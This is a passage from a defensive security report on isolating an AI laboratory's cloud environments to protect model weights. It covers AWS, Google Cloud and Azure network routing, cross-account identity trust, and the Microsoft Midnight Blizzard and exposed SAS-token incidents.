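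A laboratory can avoid depending on that date by replacing its remaining standard keys for Gemini. In *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, Yankulin, who works at Google, recommends creating each key in a dedicated project and restricting which services it can call. Enabling another service elsewhere in the organization then cannot change what the key can do. Yankulin also suggests an organization policy for API keys.

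Finding all the keys can be difficult. In the forum thread *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, a user who had received Google's warning reported checking every project in their organization without finding the key it referred to. Some keys may also be in projects outside the organization. Google tells developers who lack permission to create a key that they can make a new project outside any organization. The laboratory's organization policies do not apply there, so a researcher could upload sensitive files to Gemini through a project that the laboratory's administrators do not control.

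## How peering, transit gateways and shared networks join separate environments

Routes and firewall rules determine whether machines in separate environments can connect directly, for example for a remote login or to read from a file server. Service perimeters and guardrails do not govern these connections. Laboratories keep adding routes because separate environments still need the same software packages, build tools and staff directory.

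Suppose the invented laboratory has four virtual networks on AWS, each in its own account:

| Network | Addresses | What runs there |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10.1.0.0/16 | Small experiments and untested code |
| Shared services | 10.2.0.0/16 | Package cache, build server, staff directory |
| Training | 10.3.0.0/16 | The large clusters |
| Weights | 10.4.0.0/16 | A file server with recent checkpoints |

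The "/16" means the first two numbers of an address identify the network, so every research machine has an address that starts with 10.1. The table omits the weights buckets because machines can reach them through private endpoints, without a route between the networks. The file server needs a route, and many file servers accept requests from any machine that can reach them.

Training machines need the file server and the shared services. Research machines need only the shared services.

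### Peering stops after one hop

A peering connection lets machines in two virtual networks reach each other at their private addresses. AWS's *How VPC peering connections work* gives the steps. The owner of one network sends a request, the owner of the other accepts it, and each then adds a route to their own network's route table. The laboratory sets up three connections: research to shared services, training to shared services, and training to weights. The research network's route table now looks like this:

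| Destination | Target |
|---|---|
| 10.1.0.0/16 | Local |
| 10.2.0.0/16 | Peering connection to shared services |

An intruder on the research machine at 10.1.5.20 tries to connect to the file server at 10.4.8.30. The route table has no entry covering that address, so the network drops the packet.

Even if the intruder had enough control-plane rights to add a route sending 10.4.0.0/16 to shared services, the attempt would fail because AWS does not let traffic pass through one peered network to reach another. Research machines also cannot use the peered network's internet gateway, its VPN to the office or its gateway endpoint for storage.

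Connecting the research network to the weights network requires a fourth peering connection, which the owners of both networks must help set up. A stolen administrator login for the research account is therefore not enough to connect them, unless the same person administers both accounts.

Peering becomes tedious as networks multiply, because connecting every pair takes six connections for four networks and 1,225 for fifty. AWS's *VPC peering connection quotas* lists a default limit of 50 connections per network, which AWS can raise to 125. Many customers switch to a central hub long before they reach the limit.

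### What a transit gateway does by default

AWS's hub is the transit gateway, a virtual router that serves one region. Each network joins it through an attachment, and the gateway has route tables of its own. Two settings control who can reach whom:

- **Association** determines which of the gateway's tables applies to packets that arrive from an attachment. Each attachment uses one table.
- **Propagation** copies a network's address range into a table, so that every attachment using the table can reach that network. A network can propagate to several tables.

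According to AWS's *create_transit_gateway*, a new gateway has one default table and turns on both settings for every attachment. Once the laboratory attaches its four networks, the default table contains a route to each of them:

| Destination | Target | Route type |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1.0.0/16 | Research attachment | Propagated |
| 10.2.0.0/16 | Shared services attachment | Propagated |
| 10.3.0.0/16 | Training attachment | Propagated |
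| 10.4.0.0/16 | Weights attachment | Propagated |

Each network also needs a route to the gateway in its own route table. AWS's *Field Notes* recommends a single entry that sends all traffic for 10.0.0.0/8 (every address starting with 10) to the gateway, so engineers don't have to edit the existing tables when they add a network.

The intruder at 10.1.5.20 tries the file server again. The research network's route table directs the packet to the gateway, which finds 10.4.0.0/16 in the default table and delivers the packet to the weights network. The reply returns the same way. Nobody decided to connect the two networks, but now only the file server's firewall can block the intruder. If an engineer once set it to accept all of 10.0.0.0/8 to save time, it will let the intruder in.

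When a laboratory shares an AWS transit gateway among its accounts, by default someone in the account that owns the gateway must accept each new attachment, unless automatic acceptance is turned on. The other accounts can attach their networks but cannot change the gateway's route tables, which keeps a research administrator from opening a path to the weights.

A transit gateway concentrates power in the network account. Peering requires the owners of both environments to add routes, but with a gateway and a broad route in every network, one network engineer can connect any two environments without asking either owner. The laboratory should protect that engineer's login about as carefully as access to the weights.

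Staff laptops can also connect through the hub. Since April 20, 2026, customers have been able to attach a Client VPN endpoint, which staff use to connect from their computers, directly to a transit gateway, according to AWS's *Document history for transit gateways*. On a gateway with default settings, those laptops could also gain a route to the weights network.

### Separate route tables and blackhole routes

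AWS's *Transit gateway configuration* advises customers to turn off default association and propagation when they create the gateway. A newly attached network then has no routes through the gateway until a network engineer adds them, so a team with a new network has to wait. On a gateway already in use, engineers also have to move the existing attachments out of the default table, preferably between training runs.

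The laboratory creates one gateway table for each network. Each row in the grid below is one of these tables, and "drop" stands for a blackhole route, which discards packets for that destination.

| Packets from | To research | To shared services | To training | To weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Local | Forward | Drop | Drop |
| Shared services | Forward | Local | Forward | Drop |
| Training | Drop | Forward | Local | Forward |
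| Weights | Drop | Drop | Forward | Local |

The gateway discards packets for which it has no route, even without blackhole routes. One reason to add blackhole routes is that they still block traffic if an engineer makes the common mistake of propagating the weights network into the research table. A manually entered route takes priority over a propagated route for the same range.

A blackhole route also keeps research traffic from reaching training through a shared internet exit. Suppose the laboratory adds an exit network that both environments use. The research table then needs a default route that sends traffic for every unlisted address to the exit network. Without a blackhole route, this includes traffic for training's addresses. The exit network has its own route to training, which it needs to return replies from the internet, so it can send a research packet back through the gateway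 to the training cluster even though the research table never listed training as a destination. A blackhole route for 10.3.0.0/16 drops the packet before it reaches the exit network, because the more specific route takes precedence over the default.

Because more specific routes take precedence, a blackhole for all of 10.0.0.0/8 would not block a propagated route to 10.4.0.0/16. The blocked ranges therefore have to match the real ones. If the weights network gains a second address range, engineers have to add a blackhole for it to every route table that should block it.

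Both directions need an entry. *Field Notes* describes a test in which only the sender's table has a route to the other network. The message arrives, but the gateway drops the reply. An engineer who sees the test fail might conclude that the networks are separate, but an intruder on the file server could still send checkpoints to a research machine over a protocol that needs no reply. For protecting weights, the "drop" entries in the bottom row matter as much as those in the right-hand column.

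Giving every network its own route table becomes hard to manage as the number of networks grows. Four networks need 12 entries, and fifty would need 2,450. By default, AWS allows 20 tables and a total of 10,000 routes per gateway. Twenty research networks can instead share one table, and if it lists only the shared services, the networks can't reach one another.

### The cost of the hub

In AWS's pricing example for Ohio, each attached network costs $0.05 an hour and each gigabyte sent through the transit gateway costs $0.02. The hourly fees for four networks total about $1,750 a year, which is trivial for a laboratory.

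Sending a 2-terabyte checkpoint from training to the file server costs nearly $40, so sending one every ten minutes would cost more than $5,000 a day. The training account pays by default because it sends the data, but in November 2025 AWS began letting customers charge the receiving account or the gateway's owner instead (AWS, 2025). Bandwidth is less of a problem. Sending a checkpoint that size every ten minutes takes about 27 gigabits per second, and each attachment can carry up to 100 in each direction in each zone.

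A peering connection carries the same data free of charge within a zone, according to AWS's *VPC peering*, so the laboratory should keep the original connection between training and weights. Checkpoints will use it because training's route to 10.4.0.0/16 over that connection is more specific than its route to the gateway. The weights network then needs no gateway attachment, and a mistake in the gateway's tables can't give research a direct route to it. This design is cheaper and safer than the four-table one, and it stays practical as long as very few networks need the weights.

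AWS recommends sending traffic between networks through a firewall, which can block particular ports and record what passes. Route tables cannot do this. But the traffic then enters the transit gateway twice, which roughly doubles the data charge, and the firewall costs extra. A faulty firewall rule can also interrupt several environments at once.

When engineers move from peering to a transit gateway, they need to change both networks at the same time, or the gateway may drop the largest packets. The gateway accepts packets of up to 8,500 bytes, while peering within a region allows 9,001.

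AWS Transit Gateway can now filter some traffic without a firewall. Classmethod's *Trying Out Policy-Based Routing (PBR), a New Feature of Transit Gateway* (2026) reports that AWS released policy-based routing on July 30, 2026. An attachment can now use an ordered list of rules instead of a single route table. Each rule can match a packet's source, destination, port and protocol, and it chooses which route table the packet uses. The laboratory could use these rules to let research machines reach only the package cache, on one port, instead of everything in the shared services network.

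AWS drops packets that match no rule, but it suggests in its best practices a final catch-all rule for customers who want unmatched traffic to get through. Adding that rule for the research attachment would undo the restriction.

### Bridges that route tables do not show

Research can affect training through the shared services network even when every entry in the grid is correct. Both environments have routes to that network, and a program there can accept a connection from one and open a new connection to the other.

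A proxy is designed to relay traffic. The research machine connects to the proxy, which opens its own connection to the training cluster. The gateway carries two permitted connections and cannot detect that they are linked. The training environment's firewall won't block the relayed traffic if it allows connections from the proxy's address.

Engineers sometimes build such a relay on purpose, because peering doesn't pass traffic onward. In *Transitive routing*, marcbiggar23 asked on a Google developer forum how to reach a network beyond a peered one, and another user suggested placing a proxy in the middle network. That is reasonable advice for connecting the two networks, but in a laboratory that wants to keep them apart, the proxy would let traffic cross between them, and its owner may not think of it as part of the network's security.

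A package cache can join two environments even if it relays no connections between them. If researchers can publish packages to the cache and training machines install from it, a researcher's code can run inside the training network with training's routes and roles. A build server has the same weakness and usually more access, because it builds the container images that training runs and often holds credentials for several environments. Anyone who controls the staff directory can create or change users that both environments trust, and those users may then gain access through cloud roles that don't need a network route.

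OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services after its July 2026 incident, so this risk is not confined to invented laboratories.

To find these bridges, engineers have to examine programs as well as routes. For each machine that both environments use, they should check where it can open connections, who can change what it stores, and which credentials it holds. A cache that opens no connections to training and stores only approved packages is a minor risk, but a build server that researchers can reconfigure and that can deploy to training largely defeats the separation.

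The thorough remedy is to give each environment its own copy of a service. The training cache would accept only reviewed packages, and research machines would have no route to it. The laboratory then has two caches to run and patch, and a researcher whose experiment works in one environment may have to wait for a package before running it in the other. Separate build servers are worth such delays, because a compromised build server can reach everything it builds for. A laboratory with few engineers might reasonably keep sharing simpler services, such as the one that synchronizes machines' clocks.

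### Several accounts in one network

A shared virtual network removes the need for a hub by putting several accounts or projects in the same network. On AWS, the account that owns the network shares some of its subnets, and other accounts start machines there. On Google Cloud, a host project owns the network and shares it with service projects. In both cases, the accounts or projects keep their own permissions and bills.

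When accounts share a network, permissions still separate their resources, so a researcher can't delete a training machine in another account. But the network has a local route covering all its addresses, which lets a research machine send packets to that training machine. Transit gateway tables don't affect this traffic because it never leaves the network, so firewall rules alone have to block it.

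Firewall rules are easy to get wrong at this scale. On AWS, the training cluster's security group must be open between members for the fast network to work, so adding a research machine to that group to fix a connection problem lets the machine reach every port on the cluster. On Google Cloud, a firewall rule with no specified target applies to every machine in the network, regardless of project, so an engineer who means to open a port for one research tool could also open it on the training cluster.

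However, sharing a network avoids a transit gateway's data charges, saves address space and leaves routing to a small team. On AWS, only the network's owner can create or accept peering connections, so the other accounts cannot peer it with outside networks.

A shared network suits accounts whose machines are allowed to connect to one another, such as those of two teams working on the same training run. Research and training should have separate networks, because a mistake in a firewall rule is much less serious when there is no route between them.

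### Hubs and exported routes on Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud's peering also stops after one hop, but its administrators have less control over routes. According to Google Cloud's *VPC Network Peering*, peered networks always exchange routes to their private subnets, and administrators cannot exclude individual subnets. When someone creates a subnet in the weights network, the training network immediately gets a route to it. By default, Google's firewall blocks incoming connections, so machines in the new subnet are not immediately exposed, but it allows outgoing ones.

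Google's peering can also reach further than AWS's. Suppose the shared services network has a VPN to the office. If its administrator exports its custom routes and the training network's administrator imports them, training machines gain a route to the office network. One setting exports all the custom routes, so the administrator cannot share only some of them. For traffic from the office to reach the training network, the VPN's router must also advertise that network's addresses, which is a separate setting.

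Like AWS's hub, Google's Network Connectivity Center connects all attached networks to one another by default, a layout Google Cloud calls a mesh. Customers who want separation can choose a star layout, in which "edge" networks can reach the "center" but not one another. Customers cannot change a hub's layout later.

A star network, in which each edge environment connects only to the center, does not quite fit the laboratory. Shared services belong in the center and research at the edge. If training and the weights are also at the edge, training cannot reach the weights. If training moves to the center, research can reach it.

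As on AWS, the solution is to leave the weights network off the hub and peer it directly with training. According to its *VPC spokes overview*, Google Cloud allows this combination and the hub does not export routes learned through peering, so research gains no route to the weights.

Owners of networks on Google's hub can also filter which subnets their networks announce. They have to set these filters themselves, since Google excludes no subnets by default. A network receives every route that its group announces, so the research network's administrator cannot make up for a filter missing from the training network.

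Google is previewing another layout with separate groups for production, other work and shared services. It blocks routes between production and the other work, while the shared services can reach both. This is convenient for most companies, but it puts the shared services in the same position as in the laboratory's grid, so they need the same scrutiny.

On Azure, two networks that are each peered with a third cannot reach each other through it by default. Many customers peer each network with a central one that contains a firewall, then add routes that send traffic through the firewall, so its rules determine which networks can communicate. Azure also offers Virtual WAN, a hub that Microsoft manages. Its default route table connects all the networks that join, so a laboratory has to create separate tables to keep research networks from reaching those that hold model weights.

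### Request-only and one-way links

Much of the traffic between environments can use a request-only link, where one side can open connections and the other can only answer. AWS security groups can enforce this because they track which side opened each connection. For example, training machines can download from the package cache, but the cache cannot open connections to them. An intruder who takes over the cache then cannot use it to log in to the training cluster, though a malicious package could still get through.

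Policy-based routing is a weaker way to do this. Its rules check each packet's addresses and ports, so a rule that lets the cache's replies through could also let through a new connection that uses the same ports.

A request-only link can replace general routing for software downloads, log delivery and job submission. The training environment can collect job descriptions from a queue at regular intervals, so the research environment never has to open a connection to the cluster. A private endpoint can provide this kind of access to one service without joining the two networks.

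These links control which side can open a connection, but data still moves in both directions. A training machine that can send requests to a cache can hide data in them, and one that answers requests can put model weights in its responses. A laboratory worried about theft still has to limit how much data crosses the links and inspect what it can.

A true one-way link carries no replies. High-security sites build these links with hardware that can transmit in only one direction, but a customer cannot normally install such a device between two networks in a public cloud. Removing the return route is a poor substitute, because anyone who can edit the route table can restore it. The closest practical equivalent is a storage bucket where the research environment can add files but not read them back, and the training environment can read files but not write them. This works well for datasets and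 reviewed code. The separation then depends on permissions, and training's role must not be able to write to any other bucket that research can read.

These limits make training work slower and more awkward. An engineer whose run is failing often wants to log in to one of its machines, attach a debugger and try a fix. With no route from the research network, the engineer has to work from inside the training environment or wait for the job to send out its logs. Charts of a run's progress arrive late or with less detail. Research machines can't directly open files in the training environment, so someone has to approve a copy. A job that needs an unreviewed package stops until a reviewer is available.

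In a strictly one-way transfer, the sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived intact. Engineers have to add checksums and resend damaged files, and the receiving side needs its own alarm for missing files.

For most laboratories, request-only links are the better way to connect research and training environments, with one-way transfers for datasets and code that people have already reviewed. For debugging, engineers need time-limited access to a workstation inside the training environment, where they can view a run but cannot copy files out. Without it, engineers under pressure are likely to ask for a temporary peering connection, which somebody has to remember to remove.

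## Microsoft's test tenant breach and the roles that cross environments

Two environments with no network route between them are still connected if an identity in one has permissions in the other. In late November 2023, a hacking group used such a connection to get from an old Microsoft test environment into the email of the company's senior leaders. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and UK governments identify it as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

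### From a test login to staff email

The test environment was a separate tenant, meaning an identity directory with its own users and applications. In guidance for other defenders on January 25, 2024, Microsoft (2024) explained that the group got in with a password spray, which tries a few common passwords on many accounts. The group limited the number of accounts and attempts to avoid lockouts and alarms. It also sent its traffic through residential proxies, home internet connections that ordinary people also use, so defenders had no stable list of addresses to block. The group guessed the password of one account, which was enough to get in because the account did not have multi-factor authentication (MFA).

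From that account, the group took over an old test application. In Microsoft's cloud, an application can sign in with its own credentials, without a person, and can hold permissions in other tenants. This one had elevated access to the tenant Microsoft's staff used.

| Step | Tenant | Crosses the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a test account's password | Test | No |
| Take over the old test application | Test | No |
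| Use the application's existing permissions in the corporate tenant | Test to corporate | Yes |
| Create more applications, and a user to approve them | Corporate | No |
| Give the new applications a role that opens mailboxes | Corporate | No |
| Read and copy email | Corporate | No |

Microsoft did not publish the application's exact permissions. Splunk's *Hunting M365 Invaders* says they probably predated the attack. If so, the group used a path between the environments that already existed.

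The group read the email of a very small percentage of Microsoft's staff, including senior leaders and employees in the security and legal teams. According to Microsoft (2024), the group was at first looking for information about itself. Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, six or seven weeks after it began, by examining the logs of an interface that programs use to read email. *Form 8-K* (2024), Microsoft's notice to investors, reports that Microsoft removed the group's access on about January 13.

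Microsoft's first announcement, on January 19, reported no evidence that the group had reached source code, production systems or AI systems. By March 8, Microsoft (2024) had found that the group was using information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The emails contained passwords, keys or similar secrets, some of which customers had shared with Microsoft. Password spraying in February reached up to ten times January's volume. Microsoft still had no evidence that anyone had broken into the customer-facing systems it hosts, and the March update did not mention AI systems. Microsoft's *Form 8-K/A* (2024) warned investors that further unauthorized access might occur.

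The same second stage could happen at an AI laboratory. If an engineer has ever emailed a colleague a key to the training environment, an intruder in the office mail system can find it.

### Why a firewall would not have helped

Microsoft's sign-in and email services both accept requests from the internet, so the group could use the application's permissions from anywhere. No traffic had to pass from a test network to a corporate one, so removing every route between the two would not have stopped the group.

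The corporate tenant had granted the trust, but its safety depended on the test tenant's security. Microsoft says its rules would require MFA if the same team set up the test tenant today. MFA would have made the first step much harder, but it would not have removed the application's corporate permissions, which a dishonest tester or a better-equipped intruder could still have used.

A rule that accepted the application's requests only from known addresses might have stopped the group. But such a rule is a condition on a permission, and somebody has to remember to attach it to the right identity.

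### The same mistake on AWS

Suppose researchers at the invented laboratory want to test checkpoints from their own account. An engineer creates a role called CheckpointReader in the weights account and lets it read every checkpoint. Each AWS role has a trust policy, which lists who may take on the role. To save time, the engineer names the research account:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
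    "Sid": "TrustTheResearchAccount",
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": {
      "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::222233334444:root"
    },
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRole"
  }]
}
```

The number is the research account's, and `root` here means the whole account, not its root user. AWS's *How to use trust policies with IAM roles* warns that this form may admit more identities than the customer intended. Any user or role in the research account can now become CheckpointReader if its own permissions allow it. The research account's administrators control those permissions, so they now decide who can read the weights.

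The engineer could instead name one role, such as EvalRunner, which runs the tests:

| Identity in the research account | If the policy trusts the whole account | If it trusts only EvalRunner |
|---|---|---|
| A program running as EvalRunner | Admitted if its own permissions allow it | Admitted if its own permissions allow it |
| A researcher with permission to assume any role | Admitted | Refused, unless EvalRunner admits the researcher first |
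| A researcher with no permission to assume roles | Refused | Refused |
| An administrator | Admitted | Can get in by changing who may use EvalRunner |

Naming a role also protects against someone recreating it to gain access. When the engineer saves the policy, AWS converts the role's name into a unique ID. If someone deletes EvalRunner and creates another role with the same name, the new role has a different ID, so AWS refuses it.

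This protection disappears if the policy trusts the whole account and checks the role's name in a condition, because AWS does not convert names in conditions. If the condition uses a pattern to match several roles, anyone who can create a role that fits the pattern may get in. For staff who log in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service, the policy has to trust the whole account and use a condition.

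The laboratory's guardrail policies may not prevent the mistake either. The resource control policy from the earlier example checks which account is calling the weights bucket, and CheckpointReader belongs to the weights account, so the policy would not block its requests. The laboratory would have to extend the policy to the call that assumes the role.

Naming EvalRunner is much better than trusting the whole account, but it does not protect the weights from research administrators. The laboratory's original layout does protect the weights from them, because researchers submit jobs to the training account and no role in the weights account trusts the research account.

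### Chained roles

A program that has taken on one role can use it to take on another. The security company Praetorian points out that if role A can be used to take on role B, and role B to take on role C, whoever controls A can get C's permissions.

Suppose EvalRunner's trust policy lets a build server in the shared services account assume the role to install new tests. Anyone who can reconfigure the build server can then assume EvalRunner, then CheckpointReader, and read the weights. The weights account's policy still names only EvalRunner. A reviewer can find the build server only by reading EvalRunner's trust policy in the research account, and must then check who controls each identity it names, repeating this for every further identity they find.

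AWS limits sessions created by role chaining to one hour, but a thief with a fast connection can copy a large model's weights in less time. An intruder who still controls the first role can also start a new session when the hour is up.

Chaining also makes it harder to trace an action to a person. AWS can attach a "source identity" to a session, which records who started it and stays with it through later roles. Every role in the chain must allow this in its trust policy, or the attempt to assume that role fails. Investigators can then trace a read of the weights to a particular engineer's login, though they still have to find out whether the engineer or a thief used it.

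### Vendors and the confused deputy

Laboratories also give roles to outside companies. Suppose a laboratory hires a vendor to analyze its cloud costs and creates a role that the vendor's AWS account may take on. The vendor has many customers, and each one tells the vendor which role to use.

Another customer learns or guesses the name of the laboratory's role and enters it as their own. The vendor takes on the role, as AWS permits it to, and shows the laboratory's data to that customer. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, because an outsider tricks the vendor into misusing its legitimate access.

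AWS's *The confused deputy problem* recommends an external ID. The vendor assigns each customer a unique value, say 12345 for the laboratory and 67890 for the other customer, and sends that value whenever it acts for the customer. The laboratory's trust policy requires 12345. If the other customer gives the vendor the identifier of the laboratory's role, the vendor sends 67890 and AWS refuses the request.

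The external ID does not have to be secret, but the vendor must assign it, because a customer who could choose an ID might copy the laboratory's. AWS also advises vendors to try to assume each role without the correct ID and to reject the role if the attempt succeeds.

FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access* cites an older Praetorian survey of 90 vendors, in which 37 percent had not implemented external IDs correctly. Even a correctly implemented external ID gives no protection if someone breaks into the vendor, because the vendor holds every customer's ID. The laboratory should therefore keep vendors out of the weights account and give them only the permissions their work needs.

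AWS's own services can also be confused deputies, for example when an outsider directs one to access the laboratory's bucket. The bucket's policy can restrict such access to services acting for a particular organization, account or even a single resource.

The laboratory could also create a confused deputy itself. If a testing service can read every checkpoint and runs any test that a researcher submits, a researcher with no access to the weights could submit one that copies them into the results. To prevent this, the service has to check what the person making the request may read and limit what the test can send back, because an external ID would not help.

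### Programs that come from another cloud

A laboratory that trains on several clouds, as OpenAI does, sometimes needs a program on one cloud to read files on another, such as a Google Cloud job that needs a checkpoint stored on AWS. An engineer could give the job a permanent AWS key, but people leave such keys in code and storage, where others find them.

Workload federation avoids the key. The job requests a signed token from Google that identifies the service account it runs as, then sends the token to AWS. If the role's trust policy accepts tokens from Google, AWS checks the token and returns temporary credentials for the role. Google Cloud and Azure can authenticate outside programs in a similar way.

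The trust policy should check the token's audience, which is the service the token was made for, and its subject, which is the identity that holds it. Google issues tokens to all its customers, so a policy that trusts Google without restricting the subject could admit another customer's program.

Even with a careful policy, access to the checkpoint in AWS depends on permissions in Google Cloud. Anyone who can obtain tokens for the trusted service account can read the checkpoint. That includes administrators of the Google Cloud project, who may have no AWS login. AWS's logs show the service account but not who was using it.

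Kubernetes clusters on AWS can also issue tokens of this kind. If the weights account trusts a program in one of these clusters, the cluster's administrators can usually run their own code under that program's identity.

### Finding and limiting trust

The laboratory needs an inventory of every outside identity that can use its weights, and it has to start from the environment that granted the access. In Microsoft's case, a list of identities with high privileges in the corporate tenant should have exposed the danger of the old test program, which would have looked ordinary in a list of the test tenant's applications.

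AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can find roles that outsiders may assume, but the customer defines who is an outsider by setting a "zone of trust." If that zone is the whole organization, it includes the research account, and the tool's outside-access findings omit the trust between research and weights. For the weights account, the zone should be that account alone. A list of the identity providers that engineers have registered is also incomplete, because AWS has built-in support for Google and three others. Reviewers have to read the trust policies themselves, including the one on the administrator role that lets the management account into each member account.

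Short sessions limit how long a thief can use stolen temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, most sessions last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, with a default of one hour. These limits do not apply to a virtual machine's role, because AWS renews its credentials automatically. An intruder therefore keeps the machine's access for as long as they control the machine. Shorter sessions would hardly have slowed Midnight Blizzard, because it controlled applications that could sign in again at any time.

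Requiring approval at the time of use is a stronger control for human users. A trust policy can require MFA, as AWS documents, but it can't hold a request until a colleague approves it. The laboratory needs a service like OpenAI's AccessManager to do that, which could add a researcher to a trusted role after approval and remove them a few hours later.

Programs can't wait for approval every time they read data, but the laboratory can require approval for rare changes, such as giving a new application access to every mailbox. The requirement has to apply to powerful applications as well as people, because Midnight Blizzard used the old test application to grant this kind of access.

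Narrower permissions also help. Microsoft's email service can limit an application to particular mailboxes, and CheckpointReader could similarly be limited to the one checkpoint under test. An intruder who crossed the boundary would then get only one model, though that could still be a very large loss for a laboratory.

Removing old identities is the only one of these measures that closes the path completely. Microsoft advises customers to look closely at privileges held by unknown or unused identities. It can be hard to tell which identities are unused, because a recovery tool may run only once a year. Engineers can disable an application first, wait for complaints, and delete it later. On AWS, a trust policy that named a deleted role shows a string of letters and numbers in place of the name, which makes the leftover entry easy to spot, but a policy that trusts a whole account shows no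 such change.

### What Microsoft has removed since

Microsoft has done this cleanup through its Secure Future Initiative, a security program it announced shortly before the intrusion began. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. By then, the company had removed 5.75 million inactive tenants and 730,000 unused applications, according to the trade publication Techzine.

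Microsoft said it had retired 6.3 million tenants by April 2025 and had begun registering new tenants automatically with its security response system. In November 2025 it reported retiring another 560,000 tenants and 83,000 applications. The total is nearly 6.9 million tenants if the counts do not overlap. Microsoft had also built a separate group of tenants for testing, development and demonstrations, with strict access controls. Its program to reduce highly privileged access was 78 percent complete.

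Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives the latest figures, from July 2026. It reports 1.4 million unused applications decommissioned but no new total for tenants. It puts "cross-boundary credential isolation" at 98.7 percent, up from about 94 percent in April 2025 and 98 percent that November. This measures how far Microsoft has closed off secrets that could help an intruder move between tenants.

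These are large improvements, but the totals do not separate out the removed applications that had access to another tenant, or measure how much access the remaining 1.3 percent gives. These details matter because Midnight Blizzard needed only one application. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the program's objectives as having met their targets, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The previous report listed 28 objectives, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*.

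Microsoft now advises customers to list and classify all their tenants, and in 2026 it introduced a tenant governance feature that helps customers find them and manage them centrally. A young laboratory is unlikely to have thousands of tenants, but it may have a few that employees created for a trial or that came with an acquired company, and its administrators may not know about them.

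## Microsoft's exposed research storage and the risk of shared buckets

Midnight Blizzard had to take over an application to use its permissions. A storage token is easier to misuse because anyone who copies it gets the access it grants. In June 2023, the cloud security company Wiz found such a token in a public code repository belonging to Microsoft's AI research division.

### The link on GitHub

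The repository, on the code-sharing site GitHub, offered image-recognition models, with instructions to download them from an Azure link. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link also gave access to the rest of the storage account, which held another 38 terabytes of private files.

These included backups of two employees' workstations, in which Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. The token gave full control, so anyone with the link could also overwrite or delete the files.

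| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 20, 2020 | The token first appears on GitHub, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021 |
| October 6, 2021 | The expiry date moves to October 6, 2051 |
| June 22, 2023 | Wiz finds the token and reports it to Microsoft |
| June 24, 2023 | Microsoft revokes the token |
| September 18, 2023 | The exposure becomes public |

Neither company explained the thirty-year extension. It came the day after the original expiry date, when the public download would have stopped working, so whoever extended it probably wanted to avoid having to fix the link again.

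Microsoft (2023) said both workstations had belonged to former employees, that the link exposed no customer data and that it put no other internal services at risk. The company did not say how it had ruled out a risk from the passwords, though they may have stopped working when the employees left. Neither company said whether anyone else had used the link in the nearly three years it was public.

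Microsoft's own scanner had detected the link, but Microsoft wrongly dismissed it as a false positive. Microsoft has since fixed the cause and extended the check it provides for GitHub's scanning service. The check had looked for links to sensitive content such as disk images, and it now covers any token that grants excessive permissions or lasts too long.

### How a signed token works

Azure calls these tokens shared access signatures (SAS). A token is text at the end of a web address that lists what the link opens, what its holder may do there and when it expires. To create the kind Microsoft's researchers used, an engineer's browser downloads the storage account's secret key and uses it to sign those terms. Azure checks the signature on each request, so nobody can change the terms without the key, but it does not check who sent the request.

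The engineer's computer signs each token, so Azure keeps no list of them. The storage account looks private to an administrator who inspects it, even if a link to all its contents is on a public website. Access logs can reveal a token only after someone uses it, and only if the customer has turned on logging for that account.

An administrator also cannot revoke a single account token without replacing the key that signed it. Replacing the key revokes every other token signed with it, including any that a training run depends on.

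The researchers could have limited their token to one container or one file. Azure has since added tokens that open a single folder within a container, as despindola (2026) announced in *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available*. This suits a laboratory that keeps many models in one container, but an engineer still has to choose the narrower scope. In a storage account of the size OpenAI described for its own, one account-wide token could give access to 1,000 petabytes.

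Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything shared externally, which would have limited this leak to the files Microsoft wanted to publish. A storage account that serves public downloads also has to accept requests from the internet, so its network rules cannot protect private files stored beside the public ones.

### Tokens tied to an identity

Microsoft now recommends user delegation tokens. The token's creator signs in, and Azure issues a temporary signing key tied to that identity. According to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, the token permits an action only if both its own terms and its creator's permissions allow it, so an engineer who can only read a container can't create a token that lets someone else change it.

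A user delegation token still works for anyone who copies it. ellievail (2026), in *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*, announced a public preview of tokens that name their recipient, who has to sign in to use them. A thief would then need the recipient's login as well as the token. For files in Azure's Blob Storage, the main options compare as follows:

| Token | Widest scope | Longest life | Who can use it | How to cancel it early |
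|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with the account key | The whole storage account | No limit by default | Anyone who has it | Replace the account key |
| Linked to a stored access policy | One container | No limit by default | Anyone who has it | Change or delete the policy |
| User delegation | One container | 7 days | Anyone who has it | Remove its creator's permissions |
| User delegation with a named recipient | One container | 7 days | The recipient, after signing in | Remove its creator's permissions |

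Microsoft advises customers to make tokens last an hour or less. A one-hour token posted on GitHub would have expired long before Wiz found it. Short lifetimes protect well against forgotten links, but an intruder with a fast connection can still copy a model before a fresh token expires.

Short-lived tokens also don't suit every task. A public download link that expires after an hour, or even a week, is impractical, so the researchers would have done better to allow anonymous reading of a storage account that held only public files. A training run lasting weeks would have to keep requesting new tokens, and it needs an identity to do so. Giving that identity direct access to the storage is usually simpler.

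Customers can set a maximum lifetime for a storage account's tokens, but Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* shows that the default setting only records violations. Administrators have to select "Block" to make Azure refuse tokens that exceed the limit. Even then, the block does not cover tokens linked to a stored access policy.

A stricter option is to stop accepting account keys. Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* explains that Azure accepts these keys unless the customer turns them off, and that it then also refuses every token signed with them. Turning off the keys would have made the token on GitHub useless. It also immediately breaks any program that still signs in with an account key, so a laboratory should look for such programs before it changes the setting on storage that a training run uses.

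### When a stored file can run code

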